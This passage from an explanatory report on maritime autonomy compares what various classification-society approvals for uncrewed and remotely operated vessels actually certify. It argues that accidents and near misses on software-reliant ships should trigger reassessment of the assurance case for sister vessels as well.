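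*Reach Remote 1* reduces crew requirements by 75%, according to Krogness, so about a quarter of the crew is still needed. Reach has moved most of this remaining work ashore rather than delegating all of it to software. *Marit* depends on a different kind of evidence, because the savings from cargo ships come from having one crew watch several of them and leave routine navigation to the software. The approval of *Reach Remote 1* is a useful precedent for the communication link and the control room, but it provides little evidence about whether software can be trusted while the operator is looking elsewhere.

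### What an "approval" covers

Announced approvals can cover very different things. *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reports an approval under DNV's rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which ST Engineering describes as a world first. AUTONOMAST is a kit that makes a vessel autonomous, so the approval covers equipment that an owner could install on many ships. The ship, its crew, its route and its operations centre would still need their own assessment. Two years earlier, Kongsberg Maritime received an approval in principle for one job on three named vessels, under DNV's guidelines for autonomous and remotely operated ships.

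A certificate for a finished vessel goes further. Sea-Kit, which designs and builds uncrewed vessels, received the first Unmanned Marine Systems certificate from Lloyd's Register in 2021, according to Marine Industry News' *How safe are uncrewed boats?*. The company says it has received more of these certificates than anyone else. The number shows that Sea-Kit can repeatedly satisfy one classification society's requirements, but a buyer judging the boats' safety would also need to know how many hours they have sailed and how often people had to intervene.

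Some projects with a classification society have not yet received any approval. ABS has agreed with a shipping company, a shipyard and the navigation-system maker Avikus to study an ore carrier of about 325,000 tonnes whose bridge would be empty in low-risk conditions on the open ocean. The Maritime Executive announced the agreement in *ABS, Polaris Shipping, HHI & AVIKUS Sign Agreement for Unmanned Bridge*. ABS will use hazard identification, a functional safety analysis and a comparison with the Code, and the agreement will lead to a technical publication.

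The shipping company, Polaris, will supply measurements from real crews, including how quickly people respond. These could be better evidence than the master mariners' recollections described earlier, particularly if they include the slowest responses as well as the average. ABS is helping to develop the concept and also promises to review it independently, so the flag state should have someone outside the project check the result.

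The evidence in these projects differs mainly because the projects had different aims. DNV had to judge whether an engineer could work from shore, ClassNK certified a navigation system on a working ship, and ABS is studying when a bridge can be left empty. An owner therefore can't tell from these differences which classification society is the strictest.

### After an accident

An accident can disprove an assumption that years of uneventful voyages seemed to confirm. The Code requires an additional survey of the repaired ship when repairs follow an official investigation or fix serious failures or defects.

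Damage and repairs are too narrow a trigger for additional surveys when a ship relies on software. If the detector on one barge misses a wooden boat, an identical detector on its sister ship will probably miss the same boat. The sister ship is undamaged, so the accident alone doesn't trigger an additional survey of it. Its flag state should still reopen the assessment, because the accident weakens the evidence that its detector works. The flag state should do the same after a near miss. If an operator overrides the software at the last moment, nothing needs repair, but the division of tasks has failed in the same way as in a collision.

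An investigation should establish which row of the assurance case failed, because the remedy depends on it. A better camera would not help if the software called the operator in time and nobody answered, and a second operator at the same screen would not help if the software never detected the boat. The flag state could then correct the case for every ship that relies on the same claim. To do that, it needs information about accidents under other flags, and governments have not yet agreed on the shared data repository that would provide it.
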